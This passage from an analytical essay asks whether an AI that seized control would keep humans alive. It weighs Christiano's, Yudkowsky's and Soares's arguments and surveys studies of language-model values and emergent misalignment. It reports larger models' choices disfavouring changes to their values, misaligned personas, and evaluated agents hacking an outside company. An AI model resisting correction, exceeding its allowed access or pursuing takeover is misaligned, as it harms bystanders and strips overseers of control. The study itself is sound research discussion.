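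Yudkowsky's point is that a powerful agent won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in, which is consistent with Arnault sometimes doing good. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, and whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants it. Spending at random wouldn't help either, because he would run out of money after a little over two billion $77 purchases, and there are far more possible things to buy than that. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out on the If Anyone Builds It site that you could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't.

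This is a good answer to the people Yudkowsky is arguing with, because the fact that a sacrifice is small doesn't give anyone a reason to make it. But it does mean that a very weak reason would be enough. The $77 also overstates the sacrifice in the long run, because it compares the Earth's sunlight with the output of one star. If Arnault's fortune stood for everything the AI could eventually reach, a month's delay would cost him about $3.

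How small a reason would do depends on how the AI values its wealth. Let V(R) be the value it places on having resources R, let k be the extra value it places on people's survival, and let c be the share of its resources that sparing them would cost. The AI spares people if

k > V(R) − V(R − cR).

If the AI's values are linear, meaning that each extra galaxy is worth as much to it as the last, it will leave people alive only if k exceeds the value of cR, which for a month's delay is a third of a galaxy. Such an AI could prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, and still give up the people for a third of a galaxy's worth of paperclips. If its values are bounded, meaning that they approach a ceiling, the last third of a galaxy might add almost nothing, and even a slight concern for people would outweigh it.

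A "tiny" concern for people can thus mean that an AI would give up a tiny share of its resources, however large the total, or that it would give up only a tiny fixed amount. Greenblatt has the first meaning in mind. An AI of the second kind might spare people if its future were confined to one solar system, but not if it could reach 20 billion galaxies. Greenblatt allows for this when he says that extremely small motivations could suffice "depending on the exact preferences of the AI".

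Yudkowsky and Soares set a stricter condition on the website, where they write that the AI won't supply the 800 gigawatts unless it cares about people's survival more than "every other thing it could achieve" with the same power. This is too strict for an agent with many different wants. Someone with a large income buys thousands of things that aren't their favourite. Similarly, the AI would only have to value people's survival more than the least valuable thing it would otherwise do with the power.

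### When the price is higher

These estimates all assume that the AI has already secured its power and can wait. Greenblatt doesn't expect that an extremely small motivation to keep people alive would save them if their deaths would help the AI gain that power. He also describes three situations in which it might not save them even after the AI has won.

The AI might be impatient. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of what it hopes to gain by about 0.08%, which is about 50 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach in that month. Greenblatt's threshold is a loss of much more than a millionth from a month's delay, and a discount of only about 0.001% a year would bring the loss to a millionth. He adds that most kinds of impatience would make takeover less likely, since an impatient AI would care less about distant rewards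 and be more willing to accept a deal from people.

Several AIs might also be racing each other. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing by pausing for a month. But if two AIs each double their industry every year and one pauses for a month, it ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. If industry doubles every month, it ends up half the size. Christiano thought such conflict was the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, because a few days' head start barely changes the total resources the AIs gain but can greatly change which AI gets them. The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to spare people, so Greenblatt counts it as an exception only where they can't coordinate and where any one of them would lose a substantial part of its resources by sparing people.

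Lastly, an AI might have the preference but never act on it. People and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities, even easy ones, because finding the time and making the arrangements takes more effort than the task itself. Greenblatt thinks an AI that was rebuilding a whole planet might do better, since it would already be planning on an enormous scale, and he considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely. If it did happen, the delay would be fatal, because the AI would have to move people to safety before its industry made the Earth unliveable.

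## Whether an AI would care about people a little

An AI that had taken over could leave people alive by giving up less than a billionth of what it stood to gain, but it would need a reason to. In the comments on Soares's post "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", Christiano and Soares argued about whether it would have one. Soares used "cosmopolitan values" to mean wanting a future in which many kinds of beings live well, however strange they look. He argued that humans happen to have such values, and that other intelligent minds won't arrive at them automatically.

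Christiano agreed with that, but he objected to the claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would rather have their atoms. He thought the post implied this and Yudkowsky often said it outright.

Pseudokindness involves caring about what certain creatures want, not just liking to have them around. Someone who just liked the look of cows might replace them with better-looking cow-shaped objects. Christiano thinks people also care, very slightly, about what the actual cows want. People kill cows for beef and leather, but he doesn't think they would do it for an arbitrarily small benefit.

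### Christiano's argument

His argument can be set out in six steps.

1. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds that anyone has observed.
2. Humans collectively would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on helping whatever weak agents exist to get what they want.
3. Kindness on this scale costs an agent almost nothing, so neither evolution nor AI training puts much pressure on a mind to lose it.
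4. Human preferences are a messy collection that varies between people and within each person. The more separate preferences a mind has, the likelier it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind.
5. Whether a mind ends up slightly kind therefore depends on details of its development that nobody understands well.
6. So nobody should be 90% confident, as Christiano took Yudkowsky and Soares to be, that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness. That would make it a million times less kind than humans.

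The millionth figure is easy to defend if spending on animal welfare counts. The world's economic output is about $110 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is $110 million, and the RSPCA, a British animal charity, spends more than that by itself. One commenter replied that people devote far more to "animal wrongs" than to animal rights. People slaughter about 80 billion land animals a year for food. But they get a lot out of eating meat, whereas an AI that had secured its power would gain very little by killing people.

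Another commenter thought Christiano overestimated how widely human kindness extends. St Francis preached to animals, but Spinoza thought people could use them as they pleased. Many people have shown no kindness to those outside their own group. An AI could inherit a typical human's kindness and still not count humans as part of its group.

The claim about selection holds up well as long as kindness takes a fixed share of resources. Suppose one AI spends a trillionth of its resources on people in every round of growth, and its rival spends nothing. After a thousand rounds, the kind AI is smaller by only about a billionth. In an all-out race between AIs, kindness could set an AI back much more. Greenblatt pointed out that a patient AI could act as ruthlessly as its rivals until it was safe and be kind afterwards. That would protect the AI's kindness from selection, though it wouldn't help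 people who had died in the meantime.

The claim about messy preferences is a matter of probability. If a mind has N independent preferences, each with a chance q of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose an AI has N preferences, each with a probability q of being a preference for kindness toward people. With a trillion preferences and a q of one in a trillion, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63%. With a hundred preferences and a q of one in a thousand, it is only about 10%. Christiano says the argument works only if the preferences are fairly uncorrelated. Nobody knows N or q for a future AI. This uncertainty is a good reason not to be confident that an AI would lack all kindness, but not a reason to expect kindness.

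### One example, and how it came about

One example is not much evidence, and it may be biased, since every species could decide that its own quirks are common among intelligent minds. Christiano thinks this objection would be fair if people had reasoned that an AI will probably like art because humans do. But he argues that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, so humans aren't asking only because they happen to be kind themselves. He also thinks that the competing argument, that kindness must be rare among possible minds, is a guess supported by even less evidence than one example.

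Soares paraphrased the argument with numbers. Since the only case we have seen showed kindness, one might start with about a 50% chance that the next case will too. Arguments about how unusual human history was could lower that to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky attributes humans' unusual kindness to about ten causes. For example, early humans had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. They also used empathy to predict one another, lived mostly among allies, and later acquired religions and a belief in objective morality. On this view, other evolved species might turn out kind perhaps 5% of the time, but AIs almost never would.

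Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes kindness look less unusual. Whether he is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose each of ten independent causes adds a random amount of kindness, and each amount typically varies by as much as its average. The total would then typically vary by about a third of its average, so most species would be moderately kind. But if a species needed all ten causes, and had a 50% chance of having each one, only one in 1,024 species would be kind.

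The human causes look more like the additive case, since people without religion, for example, are often kind to animals. But AIs might lack most of these causes at once. An AI that keeps perfect accounts and has no relatives already lacks several. Christiano answers that AIs have their own causes of kindness, since their makers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to behave kindly towards users.

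Yudkowsky expects this sort of training to produce what he calls "ice cream and condoms". Evolution favoured people who sought sugar, fat and sex because these led to surviving children. Once people had the technology, they made ice cream, which isn't especially good for them, and condoms, which prevent children. An AI rewarded for kind behaviour might similarly come to want something that merely accompanied kindness during training. Christiano replies that, on Yudkowsky's own account, weaker pressures made humans kind, and that they stayed kind in circumstances their ancestors never met. Kindness to cows is an example of this, but neither it nor ice cream is much evidence about whether an AI's kindness would last.

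Christiano did find one objection compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were fairly dumb, and has had little time to act on them since they became smart. AI companies keep training their systems as the systems get smarter, which might remove any kindness that came from crude early shortcuts. He thinks this would happen only if kindness was a disadvantage in training. An AI trained to bargain hard would lose reward whenever it gave something away, but one trained to write software would seldom have to choose whether to do so. He accepts that enough training of the bargaining kind would remove kindness.

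A reader who commented on Redwood Research's notes gave only about a 1% chance that an AI that took over would spare people because of preferences it got from training. The reader's reason was that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way could probably have prevented the takeover too. Christiano answers this type of objection by saying that evolution wasn't trying to make humans kind either. He is talking about kindness that arises by accident, and the chance of that doesn't depend much on the developers' skill.

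Another commenter argued that understanding kindness is different from valuing it. A superintelligence would have to understand kindness very well to predict people, but it could use that understanding for any purpose. The commenter put the chance of an AI having no kindness at all at around 90%, and admitted the number was made up. Researchers can test whether present language models behave kindly, but kind behaviour doesn't show whether a model values kindness or only understands it.

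### The many ways to care

Soares's main reply is that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on people might still not give them what they would want. If it granted wishes, he thinks only the most careful people would word theirs in a way that left them alive and well. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it might not let the baby grow up. It could go by what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would want after long reflection, and each would lead it to do different things. A superintelligence could work out which of these standards people would endorse, but it wouldn't necessarily care about that one.

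In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares list further possibilities. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might scan everyone's brain, run the scans in a simulated world and leave them alone, and the first few to master the simulation might become permanent dictators. They don't predict any of these outcomes, because they expect that an AI probably wouldn't care about people in any such way, and that if it did, the result would be stranger than these examples.

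They also expect an AI's other preferences to distort any small concern it had for people. Even keen conservationists might remove some parasites from nature if they could, or at least anaesthetise the animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to alter them first.

Soares doubts that even humans are pseudokind by Christiano's definition, which would remove the only example of pseudokindness. He might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the money could instead help them develop into creatures who understood friendship. He guesses that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it about friendship rather than give it what it wanted. The RSPCA's neutering of cats fits this description fairly well, since cats presumably don't want to be neutered.

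This leads to his most serious reason for expecting death, which is that an agent willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on something might still spend nothing on it, because it prefers something slightly different. In *But why would the AI kill us*, he agrees with a reader that horses survived the arrival of the car because people like horses. For people to survive in the same way, he says, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than it would enjoy any of the puppets it could make from the same matter.

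Christiano answered that a helper can ask whether its help is welcome. If people were trying to help some creatures and the creatures hated the plan, most people would try something else. He imagined members of a weaker species wondering whether humans were about to murder them all. One hopes humans care a tiny bit and will leave them alone with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure humans will insist on changes as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the second has misunderstood how people try to be kind. Some utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total good, might impose such changes before thinking them through, but he considers that unusual.

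Soares had in mind a subtler failure, in which the creatures might agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Plenty of teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. A helper that gave people power before they were wise enough to use it could ruin them without overriding their wishes. He thinks a helper could avoid this only by following something like their coherent extrapolated volition instead of their present wishes.

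Christiano didn't think a helper needed to go that far to avoid killing everyone. He thought respect for people's independence and current wishes would be enough. Another commenter pointed out that a helper afraid of making mistakes could leave the creatures alone. Vladimir Nesov suggested strict non-interference, with a fixed allowance of resources, as a first approximation to pseudokindness.

Christiano's argument is stronger on the narrow question of survival. Most of the outcomes on Yudkowsky and Soares's list are bad, but people are still alive in them, at least for a while. Not wanting to die is also one of the simplest human preferences. Most people say they want to live, act accordingly, and would probably still want to on reflection, so almost any way of measuring their wishes should detect this preference. The list is therefore much better evidence that people wouldn't enjoy the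 future than that they would die. The argument about puppets does imply that people would die, but it applies to an AI that likes having human-like things around, not to one that cares about what existing people want.

Soares wrote that the conversation had shifted him somewhat towards expecting a random unfriendly AI to keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought the argument supported this to a level of at least 1 in 1,000, but was still unsure where he would end up. He also granted that it might be misleading to say everyone would die without mentioning that an AI could store people's brains and run them later. Christiano answered that this distinction matters if the AI spends only a trillionth of its resources on kindness, but that people don't have to die at all if it spends a billionth.

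An AI's small preferences about people could also be cruel. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in exercising arbitrary power. He thought he might prefer being killed to taking that risk. Christiano accepted that an AI might want things for people that they would hate, and he counts such cases in his estimate of the risk of death. He considers spite much less likely in AIs than in evolved creatures, because he can't see what an AI would gain from it in training. The commenter suggested that spite might arise if developers trained AIs to compete with one another, or tried to give them a sense of justice.

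### Whether kindness survives reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different problem. Even if an AI begins with some concern for existing people, he expects its concept of kindness to break down as it becomes more intelligent and examines its values. It might decide that existing minds are not special, and prefer to be kind to possible minds that seem more deserving. He thinks he would more likely than not reach this conclusion himself. The AI might also remain fond of something human-like, but apply that fondness to an exaggerated ideal that present humans match poorly.

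Christiano took him to mean that humans who thought for long enough would want to destroy existing creatures and replace them with better ones. He said most people would doubt this claim about human nature, and he didn't believe that reflection would remove 99% of human kindness. If humans now spend a millionth of their resources on weak agents, reflection would have to remove 99.9% of that kindness to reduce the spending to a billionth, and 99.9999% to reduce it to a trillionth.

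Habryka said his point was different. He expects kindness to change its object more than to shrink. People in earlier times might have found it strange that their descendants would do nothing for the gods in the sky. Modern people do nothing for gods because they have concluded that there are none, not because they have become harsh towards them. Habryka thinks concepts such as "agent", "existing" and "preference" may turn out to be similarly confused. He isn't sure what it means for a rat to want something, and an AI might be just as unsure what it means for a human to want something.

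If he is right, the arithmetic about percentages doesn't help, because an AI could remain just as kind but direct none of that kindness toward people. But the comparison with gods is weaker than it looks. People stopped sacrificing to gods because they came to believe the gods didn't exist, whereas an AI would have no such doubt about humans. Someone pleading not to be killed also has a preference in a fairly ordinary sense, though an AI could still decide on reflection that this preference didn't matter much.

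Greenblatt found Habryka's view implausible as a prediction about humans. He said that on reflection he might want to end his own existence so that something better could use the resources, but that this was partly because his present self would accept that decision. He thought he would still want to keep alive people who didn't want to die, and that most humans and aliens would too. He added that many agents will make promises or deals before they finish reflecting, which could commit them to some of their early kindness.

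Another commenter argued that an AI with even a little kindness would foresee this danger and avoid ways of thinking that led somewhere horrifying. Habryka replied that the process wouldn't seem horrifying to the AI. Many people have reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and pain matter and are comfortable with their reasoning, but it horrifies him. An AI might steer its reflection just as carefully and reach a kindness that humans wouldn't recognise.

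### Caring slightly and giving a slight share

An AI might also keep a slight concern for people for ever and still give them nothing. Let S be the number of stars an AI uses for its own purposes and H the number it leaves to people, and suppose that it tries to maximise

U = 1000S + 10H.

This AI prefers a star with people around it to an unused star, so in a sense it cares about people. It values their use of a star 1% as much as its own, but it gives them none of the stars rather than 1% of them, because it would lose 990 units for each star it gave away. One commenter compared this to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. He doesn't fill 1% of his pantry with apples, because he would always rather buy another peach.

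Now suppose that the AI also dislikes killing people who are already alive. If D is the number it kills, its utility becomes

U = 1000S + 10H − pD,

where p is the penalty for each death. The reader of Redwood Research's notes proposed these figures, with p equal to 1. Killing eight billion people would then cost the AI 8 billion units. This is far more than the Sun is worth to it, and far less than all the stars it could eventually reach, so the reader concluded that it would slow down its industry to spare people.

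With these numbers, the AI would wait about 21 minutes. If 10²¹ stars are within reach, it loses about 6,000 of them every second at Ord's rate, and eight billion units are worth 8 million stars. To accept a month's delay, it would need a penalty of at least about 2,000, or slightly more than two stars per life. An AI with a penalty of 3,000 would spare everyone. It still wouldn't give people anything beyond what they needed to stay alive, because it would value keeping any other star a hundred times more than giving it to them.

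An AI with the first function cares only about how matter ends up. Greenblatt agrees that such an AI would use no resources to keep people alive, because humans are just the arrangement that matter happened to be in when the AI arrived. The term for deaths makes the second AI care about what it does to people who already exist. Greenblatt thinks human motives are often like the second AI's. He says even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

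Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would give, which corresponds to yet another shape of utility function. An AI that maximises

U = (1 − ε) ln S + ε ln H

gives people exactly the fraction ε of its stars, however many it has. If ε is a trillionth and there are 10²¹ stars, people get a billion of them. With the first function, even a weight ten billion times larger gets them none.

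The argument for slight kindness therefore needs an AI that divides its resources among its wants, or one that objects specifically to killing. Christiano expects something like the first kind because he pictures a mind as an economy of many smaller agents, each with its own budget. The commenter with the peaches agreed that this describes some human behaviour and groups that have to compromise, but thought it a poor description of an ordinary AI trained by reward. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which picture would fit a superintelligence.

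### Compassion and maternal instincts

Some AI researchers hope for much more than a trillionth. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI since the 1990s, answered Yudkowsky and Soares's book in October 2025 with an essay called *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. In a 2025 online discussion of the essay with the same title, one reader took him to be using the social behaviour of mammals to argue that compassion emerges from intelligence.

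This doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which minds are possible. The main weakness is that mammals may owe their compassion to the way they live rather than to their intelligence. They raise their young, and many depend on a group. Octopuses are also clever, but they live mostly alone, don't raise their young and aren't known for compassion. An AI has no history of raising young or depending on a group. The same reader objected that compassionate people often behave without compassion as members of a company, an army or a nation. If a large group of AIs took over, each might be kind individually, but the group might still act without compassion.

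At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton made the more practical proposal that developers give AIs maternal instincts. A baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Mothers make large sacrifices for their children, so an AI with a similar instinct might protect people even during a race with other AIs, when a trillionth of kindness would be useless.

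Hinton acknowledged that nobody knows how to give an AI maternal care. Evolution had a very long time to produce it in mammals, and selected for it strongly, because mothers that neglected their babies left few descendants. Even then, evolution mostly made mothers care about their own young. Developers would have to produce an equally strong instinct without that history, and direct it at eight billion people who are not the AI's children. They would also have to make sure the AI let those people run their own lives, which a mother doesn't let a baby do.

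## What present language models show about inherited human values

Hinton's proposal assumes that developers would have to put care for people into an AI deliberately. Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, might acquire some of it without anyone planning it. A company first trains such a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, then trains it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. The model learns what cruelty is and why people mind being bored, without its developers having to explain either, because these concepts help it predict what people write.

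This gives reason to reconsider both of Yudkowsky's claims. His point about atoms applies only to an AI that is indifferent to people, and an AI that had absorbed the ordinary human objection to killing might not be. If an AI can learn thousands of values at once from human writing, it might also inherit much more of what makes a future worthwhile than any programmer could have specified.

### Barnett's argument

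In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify a function that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would and to make an AI care about that function. He thinks GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed that the first problem is easier than MIRI had suggested.

His examples come from MIRI's own writing. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said the first difficulty was that the instruction left out many other things Mickey cared about.

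Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail at tasks like these. GPT-4 generally does what its users mean and gives reasonable answers to moral questions. It also gives them openly, which matters to his argument because a model that understood human values but lied or stayed silent couldn't be used to rate outcomes. He expects developers will soon be able to ask a model how good an outcome is and treat the answer as an adequate "human value function". He thinks the complexity of human values shows that an AI has to learn them from data, but not that alignment is hard.

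He says he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values. In a later restatement, he put more weight on behaviour. Around 2015, many people worried that an AI would follow a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme, and he thinks this is a poor description of how language models carry out instructions.

### Understanding and wanting

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting people. He thinks the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because so much has to get in intact. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but are no reason to think it will. He admitted, however, that he hadn't expected GPT-4.

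Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking a superintelligence wouldn't understand people. Much of the exchange was about who had said what, but the two sides also disagreed about how useful it is to have a model that can rate outcomes. If a short piece of code can ask GPT-4 what is good, developers may not need to transmit all the complexity of human values themselves. One commenter objected that a short piece of code could also phone a stranger and ask. Another thought the comparison was bad because a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and have access to everything the AI knew. The model's advice would be much better than the stranger's, but the AI would still need a reason to follow it.

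Another commenter pointed out that better models make every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. A model that understands people well has a clear concept of what they want, but also of what they will approve of when they don't know all the facts. Training favours the simplest goal that fits the examples, so it will favour human values only if they become simpler than the other goals that fit, and better understanding doesn't guarantee that.

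Soares had a different objection. He thinks the difficult part is finding concepts that are still good when a very powerful AI pursues them as far as it can, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He doubts that ordinary people can find such concepts directly either.

Some arithmetic shows why power matters. Suppose a model rates plans correctly, except that it gives one bad plan in a thousand a higher score than any good plan. If an AI considers n independent plans and chooses the one with the highest score, the probability that it chooses a bad one is

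1 − 0.999^n.

With ten plans this is about 1%, but with 10,000 it is more than 99.99%. The same judgement could be good enough for a chatbot and disastrous for a superintelligence. But this assumes the AI trusts the scores completely. An AI that suspected that a very high score was a mistake, or asked people before acting on it, would do better.

One of Yudkowsky's critics asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Its makers trained it to predict, but that alone doesn't determine what kind of mind the training produced. Researchers have since tried to find out by experiment.

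### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible states of the world. They drew the pairs from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like a preference.

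They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ². On this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is one unit higher and each variance is a half, for example, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. A model whose choices went round in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, would fit badly. Such circles became rarer as models got larger, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest ones. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

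The best-known results are about how the models weigh one life against another. For each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to N units of it, and then worked out how much of one good was worth as much as a given amount of another. The choices of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. They also put GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If someone asks it outright, the same model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's.

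These weights are disturbing, but they give people's lives some value, so they aren't indifference. More capable models' choices also tended to go against gaining power by force, with some exceptions. More worryingly, larger models' choices were less favorable to having their values changed.

A model that ranks outcomes consistently may not act to bring about the ones it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the measurement with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If an entry won, the sponsor would supposedly fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a country that the model had ranked high or low. A panel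 of language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when they were simply urged to make a strong effort.

This is good evidence that the rankings are not goals a model works towards whenever it can. It is weaker evidence that the models have no values at all, since a conscientious translator would also do the same work whichever charity got the prize money. The models did write worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations.

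Other studies have found that the answers depend on how and where someone asks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) shows that models rank countries differently in different deployment contexts, which is evidence against treating a ranking as a fixed property of a model. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisits an earlier study of how OpenAI's models answer moral dilemmas, including whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. The earlier prompt named the dilemma, included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and always offered "Yes" before "No". With a prompt that avoided these problems, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100% of the time, and all four models in the study agreed on the trolley case.

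Six models also failed the tests in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which asked for numerical judgements in several ways and checked whether they could all come from one utility function measured in dollars. The answers often disagreed, sometimes by enough to reverse which offer was better. The study didn't compare these judgements with either-or choices, so the consistency Mazeika and colleagues found may still hold for the kind of question they asked. People have values even though their choices also depend on wording, so these disagreements don't show that the models have none. But if a model's answers don't fit a single utility function, it is hard to predict what it would do with much more power.

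### Values in everyday use

In *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic researchers Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that the company's chatbot, Claude, expresses in ordinary conversations. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to do more than state facts. They then used Claude itself to label the values in its answers, and found 3,307 different ones.

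The values Claude expressed most often were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism, in 22.9%, and transparency, in 17.4%. Claude strongly supported users' values in 28.2% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, typically when someone wanted help with something harmful. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" were very rare, and some of these cases may have been jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety training.

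This variety is relevant to Yudkowsky's claim about worth. Huang and colleagues compared their list with two standard lists of human values from psychology, and every value on those lists seemed to have a counterpart. Models evidently learn a lot of detail about human values from human writing. But a model that expresses a value when a conversation calls for it may not give that value the right weight when deciding what to do with a galaxy. Some of the variety may also come from users, since in supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one 20.1% of the time.

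The most common values are also those of a good assistant. They describe how to treat someone who asks for help, and an AI that had taken over would no longer have to take requests from anyone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations can't fully reveal a model's underlying values, and that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own answers.

### Narrow training and broad hostility

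Other experiments have shown how easily this good behavior can disappear. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write computer code with security holes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that this could make the model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and society, which had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". Their 2026 publication stressed that it differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful. Other researchers got similar effects by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

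The leading explanation is that the model starts to play a different character. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. After researchers rewarded the model for insecure code or incorrect advice, it sometimes took on another role, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters inside four models with public weights. Training on harmful examples strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas. Adjusting individual features directly could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. Fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause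 misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did.

The new character isn't always consistent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model separately on six kinds of harmful data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. Asking an AI whether it means well is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

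An AI that inherits its concepts from human writing inherits villains as well as heroes, and in these experiments a little extra training was enough to switch a model between them. The models drifted towards a type of character common in human writing, rather than towards the kind of alien goal Yudkowsky describes, such as making paperclips. This is some evidence that when a language model's training goes slightly wrong, its values will still be recognisably human. It offers little reassurance that people would survive, because a villain might also kill them, or keep them alive to mistreat them.

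### What could change in a superintelligence

If companies build a superintelligence from language models, it will almost certainly understand human values in detail, and it may start out with some inclination to act on them. The experiments give much less reason to think this inclination would last.

One threat to inherited human values is more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward usually depends on whether the model completes its task, and bystanders have no influence on it unless the developers make sure they do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation in July 2026 spent days hacking Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that AIs trained on human text can pursue a goal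 with little regard for outsiders. By Christiano's reasoning about kindness, concern for bystanders is most at risk where ignoring them earns more reward.

Reflection could also change the values an AI inherited. GPT-4o's choices imply that it values lives differently by nationality, but its answers may contradict this when it is asked directly. A more intelligent successor would presumably notice the contradiction. It might give up the ranking, as most people would hope, or keep it and dismiss its professed belief in equality as mere politeness. Larger models also express reluctance to have their values changed. If that reluctance extends beyond their answers to questions, it would make an AI more likely to keep whatever values it had, good or bad.

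A superintelligence would have options that no model has met in training. Nobody whose writing models learned from ever had the power to take the Earth apart, or to replace humanity with minds they liked better. Researchers can ask a model about such choices, but they can't observe what it does when it really has them. Soares suggested testing whether a model can extend human values to new situations by training it only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the models then in development to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition by themselves.

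Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves to language models' answers to questions about quantities such as numbers of lives. A superintelligence that maximised a sum of such logarithms would leave people a share of its resources, which would favour their survival. But the researchers didn't test whether the utilities of different goods can be added together, or whether the pattern would hold for galaxies.

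An AI that inherits its values from human writing is more likely to spare people than to create a worthwhile future. It mainly needs a firm objection to killing people in order to spare them, and that objection is among the most common ideas in human moral writing and involves few subtle judgements. Filling the universe with something worthwhile would require knowing which kinds of minds and lives are worth creating in enormous numbers, and people have written far less about that and agree on very little.

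## Whether trade, law or outside powers could protect people

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it gained something by doing so. It might want their work, or have its own reasons to respect their property. Failing that, someone far away might offer the AI something in exchange for sparing them.

### Trade between unequal partners

David Ricardo's 1817 law of comparative advantage implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his MIRI post, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

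| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours for 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
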